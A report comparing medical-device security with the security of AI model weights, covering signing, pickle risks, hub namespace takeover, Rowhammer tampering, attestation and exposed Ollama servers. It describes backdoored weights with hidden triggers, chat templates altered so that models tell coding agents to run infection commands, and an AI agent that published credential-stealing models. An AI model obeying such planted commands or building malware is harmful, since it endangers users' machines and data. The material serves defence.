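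Checking an update at installation does not detect changes made later by someone who opens the case and rewrites the memory. Secure boot addresses this by checking the software each time the device starts. A small program in permanent memory checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the software that controls the device. The manufacturer also has to decide what happens when a check fails. An office computer can be blocked from starting, but a ventilator that doesn't start could be worse for the patient than one running altered software. A device like that needs a protected backup copy of its software.

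Old versions are another problem because their signatures are still valid. An attacker could reinstall last year's software and exploit a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed. To prevent this, the device keeps a counter that can only go up and refuses any release with a lower number. To undo a bad update, the manufacturer therefore has to reissue the old software with a higher number and a new signature.

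Many older medical devices lack the hardware to verify a patch like this. The processor may be too slow, there may be nowhere safe to keep a key, or the start-up program may be impossible to change. The manufacturer can still control who delivers the patch, as Medtronic did with its representatives, but the device still cannot verify that the patch is genuine.

All four protections work for weights, and some are easier to apply than on medical devices. A modern server usually has the hardware, which an old pump lacks, to check its own operating system, then the serving software, and then the weights, and to load the model only if everything matches. If a check fails, the company can send users to another server, so nobody depends on that machine starting. Even a company that never publishes its weights needs these checks, because the files pass through storage systems and many employees handle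 them between training and serving.

The main drawback of this check is the time it takes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) estimates that an ordinary processor can take several minutes to hash a 100 GB model. That delay would be annoying on a server that restarts often, but it is hardly a reason to skip the check.

If a developer withdraws a checkpoint after finding a backdoor in it, the checkpoint's signature is still valid. Servers therefore need a minimum version number or a list of withdrawn releases to reject it. A developer that wants to return to an older model after a bad update should sign that model again as a new release, as the device manufacturer does.

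Developers should also be able to change the signature scheme, because the December statement from Anthropic and OpenAI left open whether the weaknesses they found affect signatures. A developer can re-sign its stored models in an afternoon, but a manufacturer that built one scheme into the chips of implanted devices may have no way to replace it.

### Signing a model with many files

A large model usually comes as a folder. The weights may fill thirty files, alongside configuration settings, a tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces the model works with) and often a chat template (a small script that arranges the user's messages in the form the model expects). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign all these files together. The standard comes from the Open Source Security Foundation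 (OpenSSF), an industry group.

The signing program hashes every file and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and stores the signed manifest in a separate file, so the model is unchanged. A user's program recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

A developer can also sign just the weights, but this leaves the model's templates and settings unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses changes people make to them after the weights have been signed. Signing everything and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack, but the paper reports that this is rare on open model hubs, the public sites where developers share models.

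The developer can sign with a private key that it keeps for years, but somebody might steal the key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains an alternative. Sigstore is an open-source signing service, and it works like this for a model:

1. The training program, or the developer running it, proves its identity through an existing login service.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model.
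3. The program signs the model, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log.
4. A user can check the model against the log at any time, even after the certificate has expired.

An insider who controls the training program could probably still get a model signed, but couldn't hide the signature, so the company would find out if somebody was watching the log. Sigstore's claim that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing a model as if the company had signed it is therefore a little too strong.

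Users also need to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can put a valid signature on a malicious model. IBM tells users of its signed Granite models which identity to expect, an IBM email address. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the company's certificate from the same service as the model. An attacker who took over that service might be able to replace both, so it would be safer to keep a copy of the certificate from an earlier download.

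Maruseac and his co-authors write that if the check succeeds, "the model is confirmed as untampered and authentic". But a signature proves only who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. As with a hash, a model that somebody tampered with beforehand would still pass. An untampered model could also still be unsafe to use.

Signing a model early therefore helps. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing during training and checking the signature at each later use: when someone uploads the model to a hub, a company selects it for an application, or another developer builds a new model from it.

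### Who signs models

Some large companies have started signing their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, and IBM has signed some of its Granite models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial of automatic signing by Google's security team and Kaggle, a model hub Google owns. Users uploaded their models as usual, and the site signed them in the background under each user's account. This is convenient, but it proves only who uploaded the model, which someone could have altered between training and upload.

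There seems to be no good count of signed models. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest hub, had 2.7 million models in April 2026, so the known signers probably account for a tiny share. More importantly, a well-designed medical device refuses an unsigned update, whereas users of OpenSSF's tools have to choose to run the check, and many probably don't.

### Compressed copies

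Many people who run a model on their own computer use a compressed version. Someone, usually not the original developer, has quantized it, which means converting the weights to a less precise format, for example from 16 bits each to about 4. Quantization changes every weight file, so the developer's signature no longer matches. Whoever quantized the model can sign the new files, but users then have to trust that person.

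Someone else could check a converted model file by repeating the conversion and seeing whether it gives exactly the same file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories offering models in GGUF, a common format for compressed copies, and excluded two that had no suitable files. None of the remaining 198 recorded everything needed for an exact repeat, because all of them left out details of how the conversion program had been built, although 148 had the original weights and any other conversion data available in principle.

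This does not mean anybody had tampered with the files. The researchers tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one. After they added the precision used for each part of the model and one setting of the software that built the converter, seven matched exactly. All four repositories belonged to the same publisher, so the success rate may not apply to others. But the result suggests that publishers could fix much of the problem by recording a few more details.

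Even an exact match shows only that the copy is a faithful conversion of the input weights. If those weights had a backdoor, repeating the conversion would reproduce it.

### File formats that can run code

An update to a pump is a program, so the pump has to run whatever the manufacturer sends. Model weights are numbers, and developers can store them in a file that contains nothing else, but many use a format called pickle, which can also contain code that runs when the file is loaded.

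Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving almost any object. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can include calling a function. An attacker can write instructions that run a program as soon as somebody loads the file, before the model is used. That program could steal passwords or alter other models on the same machine.

Hugging Face introduced a safer file format, safetensors, in 2022. Each file starts with a short description of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, and the file contains no instructions for it to run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes this design as preventing code execution entirely. The format does not prevent someone from changing the numbers, so users still need a signature to detect such changes.

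Pickle has been slow to disappear. *PickleFuzzer* cites a study in which monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. The rise partly reflects the growth of the whole field, and the counts include downloads from repositories that also offer the model in another format. *PickleBall* (2025) notes that developers often keep the old pickle file after converting a model.

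The main defence for pickle is a scanner that looks for dangerous instructions. *DITTO* (2026) collected Hugging Face's scan results for 8,859 pickle files in recent, popular repositories. The scanner rated 5,840 safe and 21 unsafe, and marked the other 2,998 "caution", so users have to judge roughly a third of the files themselves. Scanners also miss malicious files. ReversingLabs found some that Hugging Face's scanner had failed to read properly because they were damaged. The scanner worked from a list of forbidden functions, and other researchers had found dangerous functions missing from it.

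Storing weights in a safe format does not protect users if the same folder contains a program that their software runs. Libraries usually require the user's permission before running such code. But Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in a popular library that let a malicious repository run code despite this protection.

### A familiar name and a different model

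Programs often fetch a model from Hugging Face by its owner's name and the model's name. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an owner deleted an account, anybody could re-register the owner's name. The new owner could then upload a different model under the same model name, and programs that had used the original would download the replacement.

Users might not notice anything. If the original owner had moved the model to a new account, Hugging Face redirected requests for the old name, so the old name kept working. When somebody registered that name again, the redirection stopped and users got the new owner's model instead.

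Unit 42 showed that this could happen on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which offered models from Hugging Face in their catalogues. The team registered abandoned names, uploaded harmless demonstration attacks and gained access to the machines that ran the models. It also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could take over. After the team reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models whose owners had disappeared.

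The simplest protection is to request one exact version of a model, identified by a code computed from its contents. A company can also keep its own copy. Signatures help if the user has recorded the original publisher's key, but if a hub signs uploads under account names, the new owner of a name could get a valid signature. To prevent this, the hub would have to tie signatures to something permanent, such as an account number it never reuses.

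A later flaw in Google's software closely resembled the CareLink problem. Hadad (2026) explains in *Pickle in the Middle* that when a customer uploaded a model to Vertex AI, Google's software first put the file in a temporary storage area with a predictable name. The software checked that an area with this name existed, but not that the customer owned it. An attacker could create the area first, wait for the upload and replace the model before Google's service read it. The attacker had about 2.5 seconds to make the swap, but an automated program needed less than one. Google completed its fixes in April 2026.

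The CareLink programmer did not check its connection, and Google's software did not check who owned the storage. In both cases, a signature made before the transfer and checked after it would have exposed the replacement.

### Malicious models in 2026

Other attacks in 2026 relied on tricking users. In May, a Hugging Face repository copied the description of a real OpenAI model and told users to run a program that stole passwords from Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the repository reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. The attackers almost certainly inflated the download count, so it is a poor measure of how many people they harmed.

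In November, the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models in GGUF format. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Loading the files did no harm. The attackers had changed the chat templates so that two of the models began every answer with a command that would infect the computer if the user ran it. The other three gave similar commands to AI coding agents. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files. The scan found very few malicious models, but it checked for particular tricks in templates and at the ends of files, and would not have found a backdoor in the weights.

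The same month, the security company JFrog caught an AI agent publishing models that stole login details. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the agent exposed its own secrets in its first test. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

The Next Web (2026) reports that the company Protect AI scanned more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them. A suspicious instruction may be harmless, so the 352,000 figure is not a count of attacks.

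Signatures would have helped in some of these cases:

| Case | Would a signature check have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Reused account name | Yes, if the user had the original publisher's key |
| Model replaced during upload to Vertex AI | Yes, if the owner signed it first and Google checked before loading |
| Copy of an OpenAI model | Only if OpenAI had signed the original and the user looked for that signature |
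| Altered chat templates | No, because the attackers owned the accounts and could sign their own files |
| Models published by an AI agent | No, for the same reason |

Device manufacturers rarely face the last two problems, because a pump accepts software only from its own manufacturer. People who use open models choose among thousands of publishers, so they also need a way to judge which to trust.

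### Changes in memory

Checking a signature when the weights are loaded does not detect later changes to them. The weights may stay in memory for weeks, and someone who controls the server could change them there without touching the file.

An attacker may not need full control to damage a model. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge, and certain patterns of use can change neighbouring bits, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show this on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Changing a single bit cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. One bit can matter this much because some bits determine how large a number is. In a common 16-bit format, changing one of these bits can turn a weight of 0.01 into about 655.

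The researchers had switched off error correction, which stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single wrong bit and detect two. NVIDIA recommended switching it on. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changed 500 to 23,500 times as many bits as earlier attacks, enough to overwhelm error correction. On one GPU with error correction on, the attack caused a crash about once an hour and also took control of the whole machine from an ordinary user's program.

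The attacker must be able to run a program on the same GPU as the victim. The GPUThor tests covered four workstation GPUs, and large data centres often use GPUs with a different type of memory, so the numbers don't apply to those data centres. A company that never shares its GPUs with strangers is much less exposed, though an intruder with a limited account might still use the method to gain more control.

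A sudden collapse in accuracy is also easy to notice. The tampering in *GPUBreach* (2026) is more worrying because the attack gained access to other programs' GPU memory and changed the code that ran a model, which degraded its answers less obviously. An attacker with that much access could presumably make more deliberate changes to the weights too.

NVIDIA published guidance on GPUThor in August 2026. OSG (2026), a notice to research computing centres, mentions that the attack had no CVE identifier, so a tool that only matches inventories against the CVE catalogue would miss it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the researchers would release their code on 15 November.

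A company can limit the damage by regularly reloading the weights from a verified file or hashing the copy in memory. If it does this every hour, a one-time change will last an hour at most. But an intruder who controls the server can change the weights again or make the checking program report that nothing has changed.

### Attestation and confidential computing

Attestation is meant to let a customer check what a server is running without relying on the server's own report. When the machine starts, a protected part of the hardware records a hash of each program before it runs. A customer can then send a random number, and the hardware signs it together with the hashes, using a key the chip maker built in. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old reply. The customer compares the hashes with values the developer has published. If the verified serving software also hashes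 the weights, the customer can check that the server loaded the right model.

Confidential computing adds protection while programs run. The processor isolates them and encrypts their memory so that other programs, and even the machine's administrator, cannot read it. Some designs also detect or block changes to that memory. A developer could use this to run its model on a hospital's computers without giving the hospital's staff access to the weights.

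Attestation normally covers only what the machine loaded, so an attacker may still exploit a flaw in the approved software later. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secret keys from processors designed for confidential computing, often with physical access to the machine, and someone with such a key could forge an attestation. A developer can guard its own data centre against physical attacks, but confidential computing is most attractive when the machine is in the hands of someone the developer does not trust, who therefore has physical access.

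Encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU takes time, which tends to matter most when loading a large model and least during a long calculation. Faults are also harder to investigate because engineers can't look inside the system. Each software update changes the hashes, so a company that updates its servers several times a day has to publish new ones just as often. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* proposes checking weights on the GPU itself, with hardware evidence that the check took place, which could remove some of the delay.

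### Testing a model by its answers

Most customers of a hosted model can see only its answers. If they suspect that the company or an intruder has substituted another model, they can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy, or with answers they saved when they last trusted the service.

Because a model's output can vary from run to run, the customer has to ask the same question many times and compare how often each answer appears. If the genuine model answers "yes" 70% of the time and the substitute 60%, about 400 answers from each would usually be enough to tell them apart. If the substitute answers "yes" 69% of the time, the customer would need around 38,000 from each. Asking many varied questions helps, as does using a service that reports the probability the model assigned to each word.

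These tests are good at detecting when a whole model has been replaced, such as a large model with a small one. They are much worse at detecting careful tampering, because even a million ordinary questions will not reveal a backdoor that responds to one odd phrase. Harmless changes can also cause false alarms, since compressing the model or running it on a different kind of server may change its answers slightly. An intruder who recognised the test questions could send those to the genuine model and everything else to the altered one, so the customer should mix the test questions with normal use.

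Comparing the weights directly is more sensitive, but Liu and Tsai found that it also has limits. Two untampered conversions of the same model on different machines can produce slightly different weights. In their tests, scattered changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed among these differences, and their statistical test did not detect a small, targeted change. They concluded that a check should require an exact match. A developer can do that by hashing its own files, but a customer who sees only the model's answers can't make that comparison.

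## Living with systems that cannot be fixed

Some medical device flaws are never fixed because the manufacturer has closed, the device lacks the memory for new software, or a supplier has stopped maintaining a component. The hospital then has to replace the device or protect it with measures outside the device. Some AI systems are in a similar position, especially models whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

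### Protection, not age

IMDRF's *Principles and Practices for the Cybersecurity of Legacy Medical Devices* (2023) keeps the regulators' earlier definition of a legacy device as one that nobody can reasonably protect against current threats, whatever its age. An unchanged device can therefore become a legacy device overnight if somebody publishes a new attack.

The word "reasonably" leaves room for disagreement. A hospital could keep hackers out of almost any pump by disconnecting it from the network, but whether that is reasonable depends on how much the staff need the connection. IMDRF accepts that many devices now in use meet the definition, but doesn't estimate how many.

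### Four stages of support

IMDRF divides a device's life into four stages. Responsibility for security moves from the manufacturer to the hospital along the way.

| Stage | When it applies | Manufacturer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Before sale | Designs and tests security, and plans for components that will lose support early | Tells manufacturers what it needs |
| Support | The device is on sale and suppliers maintain its main components | Supplies patches, warnings, an SBOM and the expected end dates | Installs patches, limits network access, keeps an inventory |
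| Limited support | Sales have ended, or the device relies on an unsupported component but the hospital can still protect it | Patches what it can and recommends extra protections | Adds the protections and plans for a replacement |
| End of support | All service has ended, or an unsupported component leaves the device without reasonable protection | Announces this publicly and keeps any remaining legal duties, such as reporting injuries | Replaces the device, or accepts the risk and protects it alone |

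The handover should begin two to three years before support ends, to give the hospital time to budget for a replacement. The manufacturer should contact its customers directly and publish the notice where second-hand buyers can find it. The hospital should ask whether it has the staff, tools and money to protect the device without the manufacturer, whether it could still use the device off the network, and what would happen to patients without the device.

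An unsupported component can move a device into a later stage ahead of schedule. Suppose a supplier stops supporting a pump's operating system five years before the pump's end date. The manufacturer first works out whether patients could be harmed. If not, the pump stays in the support stage and the manufacturer tells its customers. If patients could be harmed, the manufacturer should try to replace the operating system. If it can protect the pump only by working around the old system, the pump moves to limited support. If the workaround also fails, the pump moves to end of support.

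The scheme depends on the hospital being able to take over the work. IMDRF admits that many organisations lack the staff and resources, and that legacy devices can then stay in use indefinitely. It suggests a more gradual handover there, but only where the manufacturer finds this feasible.

### Flaws found years after purchase

A hospital may own a device for years before a flaw in it becomes public. *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services* (Bracciale, Loreti and Bianchi, 2023) searched 92 million public purchase records from 36 countries for devices named in US government security advisories. It found 14,478 matching purchases by 1,241 health facilities. On average, the flaw became public 3.2 years after the purchase, so even a hospital that installed every patch on the day of the announcement would have used a vulnerable device until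 then.

The average covers only purchases made before the announcement, because the researchers assumed that later buyers received a patched product. Even for those earlier purchases, it may be too low. Romania supplied about 30% of the matches, and its records began only in 2020, which leaves little room for long gaps between purchase and announcement. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet. Some matches were for spare parts or supplies, which suggest that a hospital had the device but don't show when it bought it.

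The study rated 20% of the flaws critical, compared with 9.8% for products generally. This is weaker evidence than it appears that medical devices are worse than other products, because the researchers seem to have counted purchases, so a critical flaw in one popular pump would count many times, and they looked only at flaws that had received a government advisory. The paper also gives two totals for distinct flaws, 661 in the abstract and 150 in the results. Its finding about causes is more useful. The most common weakness, at 9% of cases, was a password or other credential built into the software, which a manufacturer could have avoided during design.

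### Recall, isolation and separate networks

Medtronic's 2019 recall of MiniMed insulin pumps was the most complete remedy, because it took the flawed product out of use. Menon explains that an attacker could have changed a pump's settings to give too much insulin or none. But patients needed their pumps, so they had to keep using the flawed ones until replacements arrived. Meanwhile, the FDA told them to keep the pump within their control, not to share its serial number, and to check their blood sugar often.

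Recalls also miss devices that nobody can find. Bracciale and colleagues describe a ventilator recall, unrelated to hacking, in which the manufacturer still could not account for 8,957 machines two years later.

Hospira's LifeCare infusion pumps had flaws that could let an attacker change the dose of a drug. In May 2015 the FDA advised hospitals to assess the risk and follow Hospira's instructions, which included isolating the pumps from the internet and untrusted networks. Isolation keeps a device in service, but the device loses the functions that need the connection. Some pumps receive new drug limits over the network, and if the hospital disconnected them, a nurse or technician would have to load the limits by hand.

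A January 2020 warning covered GE Healthcare central stations and servers that collect readings from bedside patient monitors. Total isolation would not have worked because this equipment has to communicate with the monitors. An attacker who took control of it might have interfered with the alarms, and the traffic could have looked normal. While GE worked on a patch, the FDA recommended putting the monitors on a network separate from the rest of the hospital, with firewalls and VPNs.

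Abbott used a similar approach for implants. In 2018 it issued new firmware for some of its defibrillators, and doctors could switch off radio communication in those that could not accept it. Switching it off blocked the attack but presumably also ended remote monitoring for those patients.

### WannaCry and old software

WannaCry is the usual example of what happens to hospitals that run old software. The ransomware spread between Windows computers in May 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The UK's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, and the NHS estimated that hospitals cancelled around 19,000 appointments. The ransomware infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the total. Some hospitals disconnected uninfected machines as a precaution.

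Most of the NHS computers that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. The attack therefore succeeded mainly because an available patch had not been installed, not because the equipment could not be fixed. The audit office also concluded that better management of internet firewalls would have protected the trusts whether or not they had patched, which is good evidence for using protections outside the computer against this kind of attack. Microsoft released an emergency patch even for Windows XP, three years after ending support for it. IMDRF names WannaCry as a case in which a manufacturer may need to act after its normal duties have ended.

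### How well hospitals use outside protections

Isolation and separate networks are compensating controls, which are protections added around a product that lacks its own. IMDRF also lists locked rooms, restrictions on USB drives, removal of remote access, backups and monitoring.

Network segmentation divides a network into parts and limits the traffic between them. A firewall might let an old scanner send images to the archive but block all its other traffic, so that an infected office computer could not reach the scanner. A hospital often can't install security software on an old device, so it monitors the device's network traffic instead. If a scanner that normally contacts one archive contacts 50 other machines, staff should investigate.

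Hospitals seem to apply segmentation unevenly. In 2020 Unit 42 reported that 72% of the virtual networks it examined in US health care mixed connected devices with ordinary computers, so malware on a laptop could spread to a device. The security company Claroty later found that 22% of hospitals had devices that linked the visitors' Wi-Fi to internal networks. Both companies sell products for these problems, and the figures do not measure how often an attacker could have harmed a patient.

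Segmentation has limits even when a hospital does it well. IMDRF warns manufacturers not to rely on firewalls or segmentation alone, because these create work for hospital staff and can interfere with care or cut a device off from the patient records it is meant to use. A hospital's firewalls and segmentation also don't protect an insulin pump that a patient wears outside the hospital.

A safe fallback mode keeps a device's essential function going when the rest fails or comes under attack. The FDA recommended such modes in 2013. An infusion pump, for example, might ignore all network commands and keep delivering the last dose a nurse confirmed. But a fallback can also cause harm, as it did for the patient whose defibrillator went into backup mode and gave unnecessary shocks. There seems to be no good count of how many hospitals monitor their devices closely or rehearse working without them.

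### Legacy systems in AI

The AI field has no agreed definition of a legacy system, but IMDRF's definition of a legacy device can be adapted by replacing "device" with "system". Four kinds of AI system could meet the adapted definition.

Downloaded open weights are the clearest case. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* points out that a company hosting a model can watch for abuse and close accounts, while people who download weights can copy, convert and retrain them in places the developer will never see. The developer can delete a flawed model from its own page, but existing copies will keep working. Whether a flawed open model is a legacy system depends more on how people use the weights than on the weights themselves. A model that can be tricked into giving harmful answers may be safe enough for sorting one person's holiday photos offline, but nobody could reasonably protect it if it answered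 emails from strangers and could make payments.

A model fine-tuned from a flawed base can also become a legacy system. If the organization that fine-tuned it has deleted the training data, as a hospital might to protect patients' privacy, it may be unable to correct the model or rebuild it from a clean base, even though the model still works.

Unmaintained serving software is more common. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year to find servers running Ollama, the program in which Wiz had found a serious flaw in 2024. Version 0.1.33, the last one with that flaw, was the most common version over the whole year. The share of servers with the flaw rose from 7.9% to 9.3%, although a free fix was available before the study began.

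The researchers also followed servers affected by five known flaws, and at most 2.9% upgraded while staying at the same internet address. Between 30% and 65% disappeared. The share of vulnerable servers fell, when it did, mainly because new servers arrived with newer software. The true upgrade rate is probably somewhat higher, since the researchers counted any server that changed its address as having disappeared. Some of the servers running old versions may also have been decoys that security companies set up to attract attackers.

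Other software is neglected in the same way. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, reports that the share held by the oldest versions of four business products barely changed in more than two years, probably because their owners had abandoned them. Owners who still pay attention can upgrade quickly. Typically only 1.9% of servers running Cleo, a file-transfer product, upgraded each month until a ransomware gang claimed attacks on it. By January 2025, 63% of the servers still online had moved to a newer version.

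The remaining legacy systems are accelerators, the chips that train and run models. A company can update most of an accelerator's software, but not the start-up program or keys that the manufacturer permanently built into the chip, and attestation depends on these. In 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the permanent start-up program of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, a mobile chip used in the Nintendo Switch. NVIDIA could fix the flaw in new chips but not in those already sold. If a data centre accelerator had a similar flaw, its owner, like a hospital with an unfixable device, would have to replace the chip or control who can get near it. Large AI companies replace their chips every few years anyway, but smaller firms may then buy the old ones.

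### Inference servers open to the internet

Many people who run their own models leave the server open to anyone on the internet. The model server Ollama requires no password, and although it accepts connections only from its own computer by default, a common Docker installation opens it to other machines.

Published counts vary widely because researchers count different things. Xu and colleagues and SentinelLABS each followed Ollama servers for months, while LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives a single count. Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) reports a November scan by the security company Rapid7. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) covers a VPN company's count, which includes other AI services, only 2% of which had a login check. The largest figure comes from the scanning company Censys, which included 44 AI-related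 products.

| Source | What it counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Ollama, on one day | 13 February 2026 | 16,059 |
| Xu and colleagues | Ollama, every address seen | One year to February 2026 | 152,137 |
| SentinelLABS | Ollama, every server seen | 293 days | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | Ollama | February 2026 | About 12,000 |
| Cornelißen | Ollama | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |
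| Paganini | AI endpoints | September 2026 | 36,769 |
| Pogorelec | All AI-related software | July 2026 | 267,915 |

The figures above 150,000 for Ollama are totals over many months. Half the addresses in the year-long study appeared on five days or fewer, so the number of servers open at any one time was much lower. A fair estimate for early 2026 is between 10,000 and 20,000. Rapid7's lower figure may reflect a different method rather than a decline. The Censys total rose by 63% in nine months, but more than 40% of it was n8n, which automates work between programs and does not run models. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*, repeats Censys's caution that a reachable server is not necessarily vulnerable or compromised.

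Attackers do find these servers, though. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated badly configured model servers. The first malicious request came within five hours, and the decoys received 426,832 requests in four weeks. About three quarters of the requests were only for information about the server, such as which models and versions it had.

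Rapid7 found signs of outsiders on 4,209 (54.8%) of the 7,675 servers it examined. Most were marker entries in the list of models, apparently left by someone testing whether the server would accept commands. Some appeared in June and were still there in November, so the owners had probably not looked at the list for five months. On 55 servers, the entries contained paths to sensitive files, such as password files, although this does not show that the attackers read them.

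Ollama lets anyone who can reach it download, create, copy and delete models. An outsider could tamper with a company's system by deleting the model it uses and putting another one under the same name, and the company's programs would go on sending it questions. Rapid7 found 1,190 servers listing models under names such as "gpt-4o", which were probably small models that somebody had renamed. A name therefore doesn't reliably identify a model, though this finding doesn't show that anyone swapped a model to deceive its users. Retraining a model through an open server looks harder. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, a 2025 study, found that outsiders could reach fine-tuning functions in only two serving programs, Jan and vLLM.

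Hosting companies could help close these servers. Xu and colleagues traced 47% of their observations to ten cloud and hosting providers, which could warn customers or block the Ollama port by default. This would help little with servers in people's homes, whose owners are hard to identify.

### Compensating controls around a model

The controls that hospitals use around old devices have fairly close equivalents for models. Isolation is the easiest to apply. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) advises operators to let only the local machine reach the model server where possible, and to put any remote access behind a login or a VPN. Cornelißen adds that the server should have access only to the outside sites it needs, so that an intruder can't make it fetch a model from elsewhere. However, a rule in `ufw`, a common Linux firewall, does not block a port that Docker has opened,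 because Docker's traffic bypasses it.

Isolating a server keeps outsiders from reaching it but does not remove a backdoor from the model's weights. A pump on a separate network is fairly safe because an attacker has to send it commands. With a backdoored model, the attacker may have finished their work before anyone downloaded it, and the trigger could arrive in an ordinary document from an authorised user.

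Restricting the permissions of a model that cannot be fixed limits the damage it can do. SentinelLABS found that 48% of the Ollama servers it observed advertised tool calling, which lets a model use other programs. A hospital might let a model read one patient's record and draft a prescription, but not send it to the pharmacy. A wrong dose in the draft could still harm the patient if the doctor signed it without noticing.

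Output checks are meant to catch that kind of error. A simple program can reject any dose above a fixed limit, however someone has altered the model. But it will accept a dose that is within the limit and wrong for the patient. A second model could look for subtler errors, though it might share the first model's flaw if both came from the same base model.

A model's fallback can be an older model, a simpler program or a person. These are easier to arrange than a fallback for a pacemaker, but they work only if the hospital has enough staff who still know how to do the job.

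### Retirement notices

Companies that host models also announce end dates, but customers lose access to a hosted model when the company retires it, so no legacy system remains. They have to move to another model, even if they haven't finished testing it. A medical device usually still works after it loses support, and the hospital can keep using it at its own risk.

The notice is also much shorter. Anthropic's policy promises at least 60 days for publicly released models, compared with IMDRF's two to three years. In August 2025, OpenAI removed several older models from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, then restored GPT-4o for paying users after complaints. Sixty days may be enough to replace a model that suggests email subject lines, but a hospital would struggle if it had to test a new model on patient records, train its staff and perhaps seek a regulator's approval. Such a customer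 should negotiate a longer notice period in its contract.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The promise does not give customers continued access to retired models, but it would let Anthropic investigate one if someone later suspected tampering.

Published model weights come with even less support than medical devices. A developer can stop answering questions about an old model, and it often has no list of who downloaded it. The most useful device duties to copy would be a public support date and a final notice listing known weaknesses, recommended protections and possible replacements. Neither would require a recall. The developer could also offer a mailing list for people who want security warnings.

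### A lifecycle plan for one model

Suppose a hospital wants to use an open-weight model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened during a stay. The hospital discharges 80 patients a day and plans to start using the model in January 2027.

Before then, the hospital asks how long the publisher will answer security reports. If there is no clear answer, it sets its own dates, with a review in January 2029 and replacement by January 2030. It names one person to follow the publisher's announcements, since the publisher does not know the hospital exists. It records the model's hash and lineage, and collects 300 past cases with summaries that doctors have checked. If it fine-tunes the model, it also makes sure it may lawfully keep the training data, which it will need to rebuild the model on another base.

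During the support stage, the model runs on a server that has no internet access and that only the patient record system can reach. The model can read the relevant patient's record but can't change it. The hospital patches the serving software regularly and reruns the 300 cases after each change. A doctor signs every summary. Because busy people tend to skim text that is usually right, a second doctor compares four summaries a day with the full records.

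That makes 120 careful checks in 30 days. If tampering put an error in 1% of summaries, and the second doctor recognised every error, the checks would have about a 70% chance of catching at least one in that time. If the error appeared only with a rare phrase, in one summary out of 10,000, the chance would be about 1%. The checks are therefore mainly useful for catching common faults.

Limited support begins when the publisher stops answering reports about the model, or when new versions of the serving software no longer run it. The hospital then stops adding new uses and starts testing a replacement on the 300 cases. Testing should start before the hospital's own end date for the model, because the first candidate may be worse than the current model.

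The hospital should have switched by January 2030. If no replacement is good enough, a senior manager can approve a short extension in writing, after considering the risk to patients if someone has tampered with the model and the risk to them if the hospital stops using it. The second risk is fairly small here because doctors can write the summaries themselves. Writing 80 summaries a day at six minutes each would take eight hours of doctors' time, which is expensive but possible for a few weeks.

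This fallback also means that if the publisher confirms a backdoor in the base model in 2028, the hospital can switch the model off the same day. It then has to find the summaries the model has already written and decide which ones doctors should review, so it needs a record of which model version drafted each one. Practising a day without the model once a year would show whether staff can still manage.

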